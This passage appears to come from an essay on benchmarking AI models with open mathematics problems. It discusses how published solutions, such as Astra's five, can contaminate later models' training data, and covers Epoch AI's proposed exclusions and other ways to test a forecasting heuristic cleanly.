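People publish solutions to open problems, which they mostly don't do for private benchmarks and cyber ranges. Epoch AI's paper on the benchmark briefly summarizes Astra's five solutions, and mathematicians will discuss them. Models have no internet access during the test, but a later model may have learned the proofs in training. If it then solves problem 548 every time, the pass rate will have risen as the heuristic predicts, but possibly because the model remembers the answer. The same applies to the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release.

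All 68 problems were still unsolved in August 2026, so models trained only on earlier data can't have memorised a solution, as Epoch AI points out. For later models, Epoch AI proposes excluding every problem solved before the model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. For a model trained on data up to the end of 2026, that would exclude at least the five problems Astra solved, leaving at most 63, none of which Astra has solved.

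This is a fair way to compare models, but it removes the problems for which the heuristic makes a forecast. If the new model solved six of the 63, it would clearly be better than Astra, but the result would neither confirm nor refute the heuristic, because Astra had no recorded success on those six.

A developer could run a cleaner test by giving the old problems to a successor trained on data from before the solutions appeared, such as a later version given only more reinforcement learning. Testers could also keep new solutions private until they had tested the next generation, as Epoch AI does with the known answers to most of FrontierMath Tiers 1–4, but few mathematicians would want to wait months for the proof of an important conjecture.

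Epoch AI notes that if a later model can't solve a problem that an earlier one solved, the later model is presumably worse at mathematics. Having the published solution in its training data could only have helped it, so repeated failures on problems 548 and 571 would count against the heuristic, even though repeated successes would prove little.
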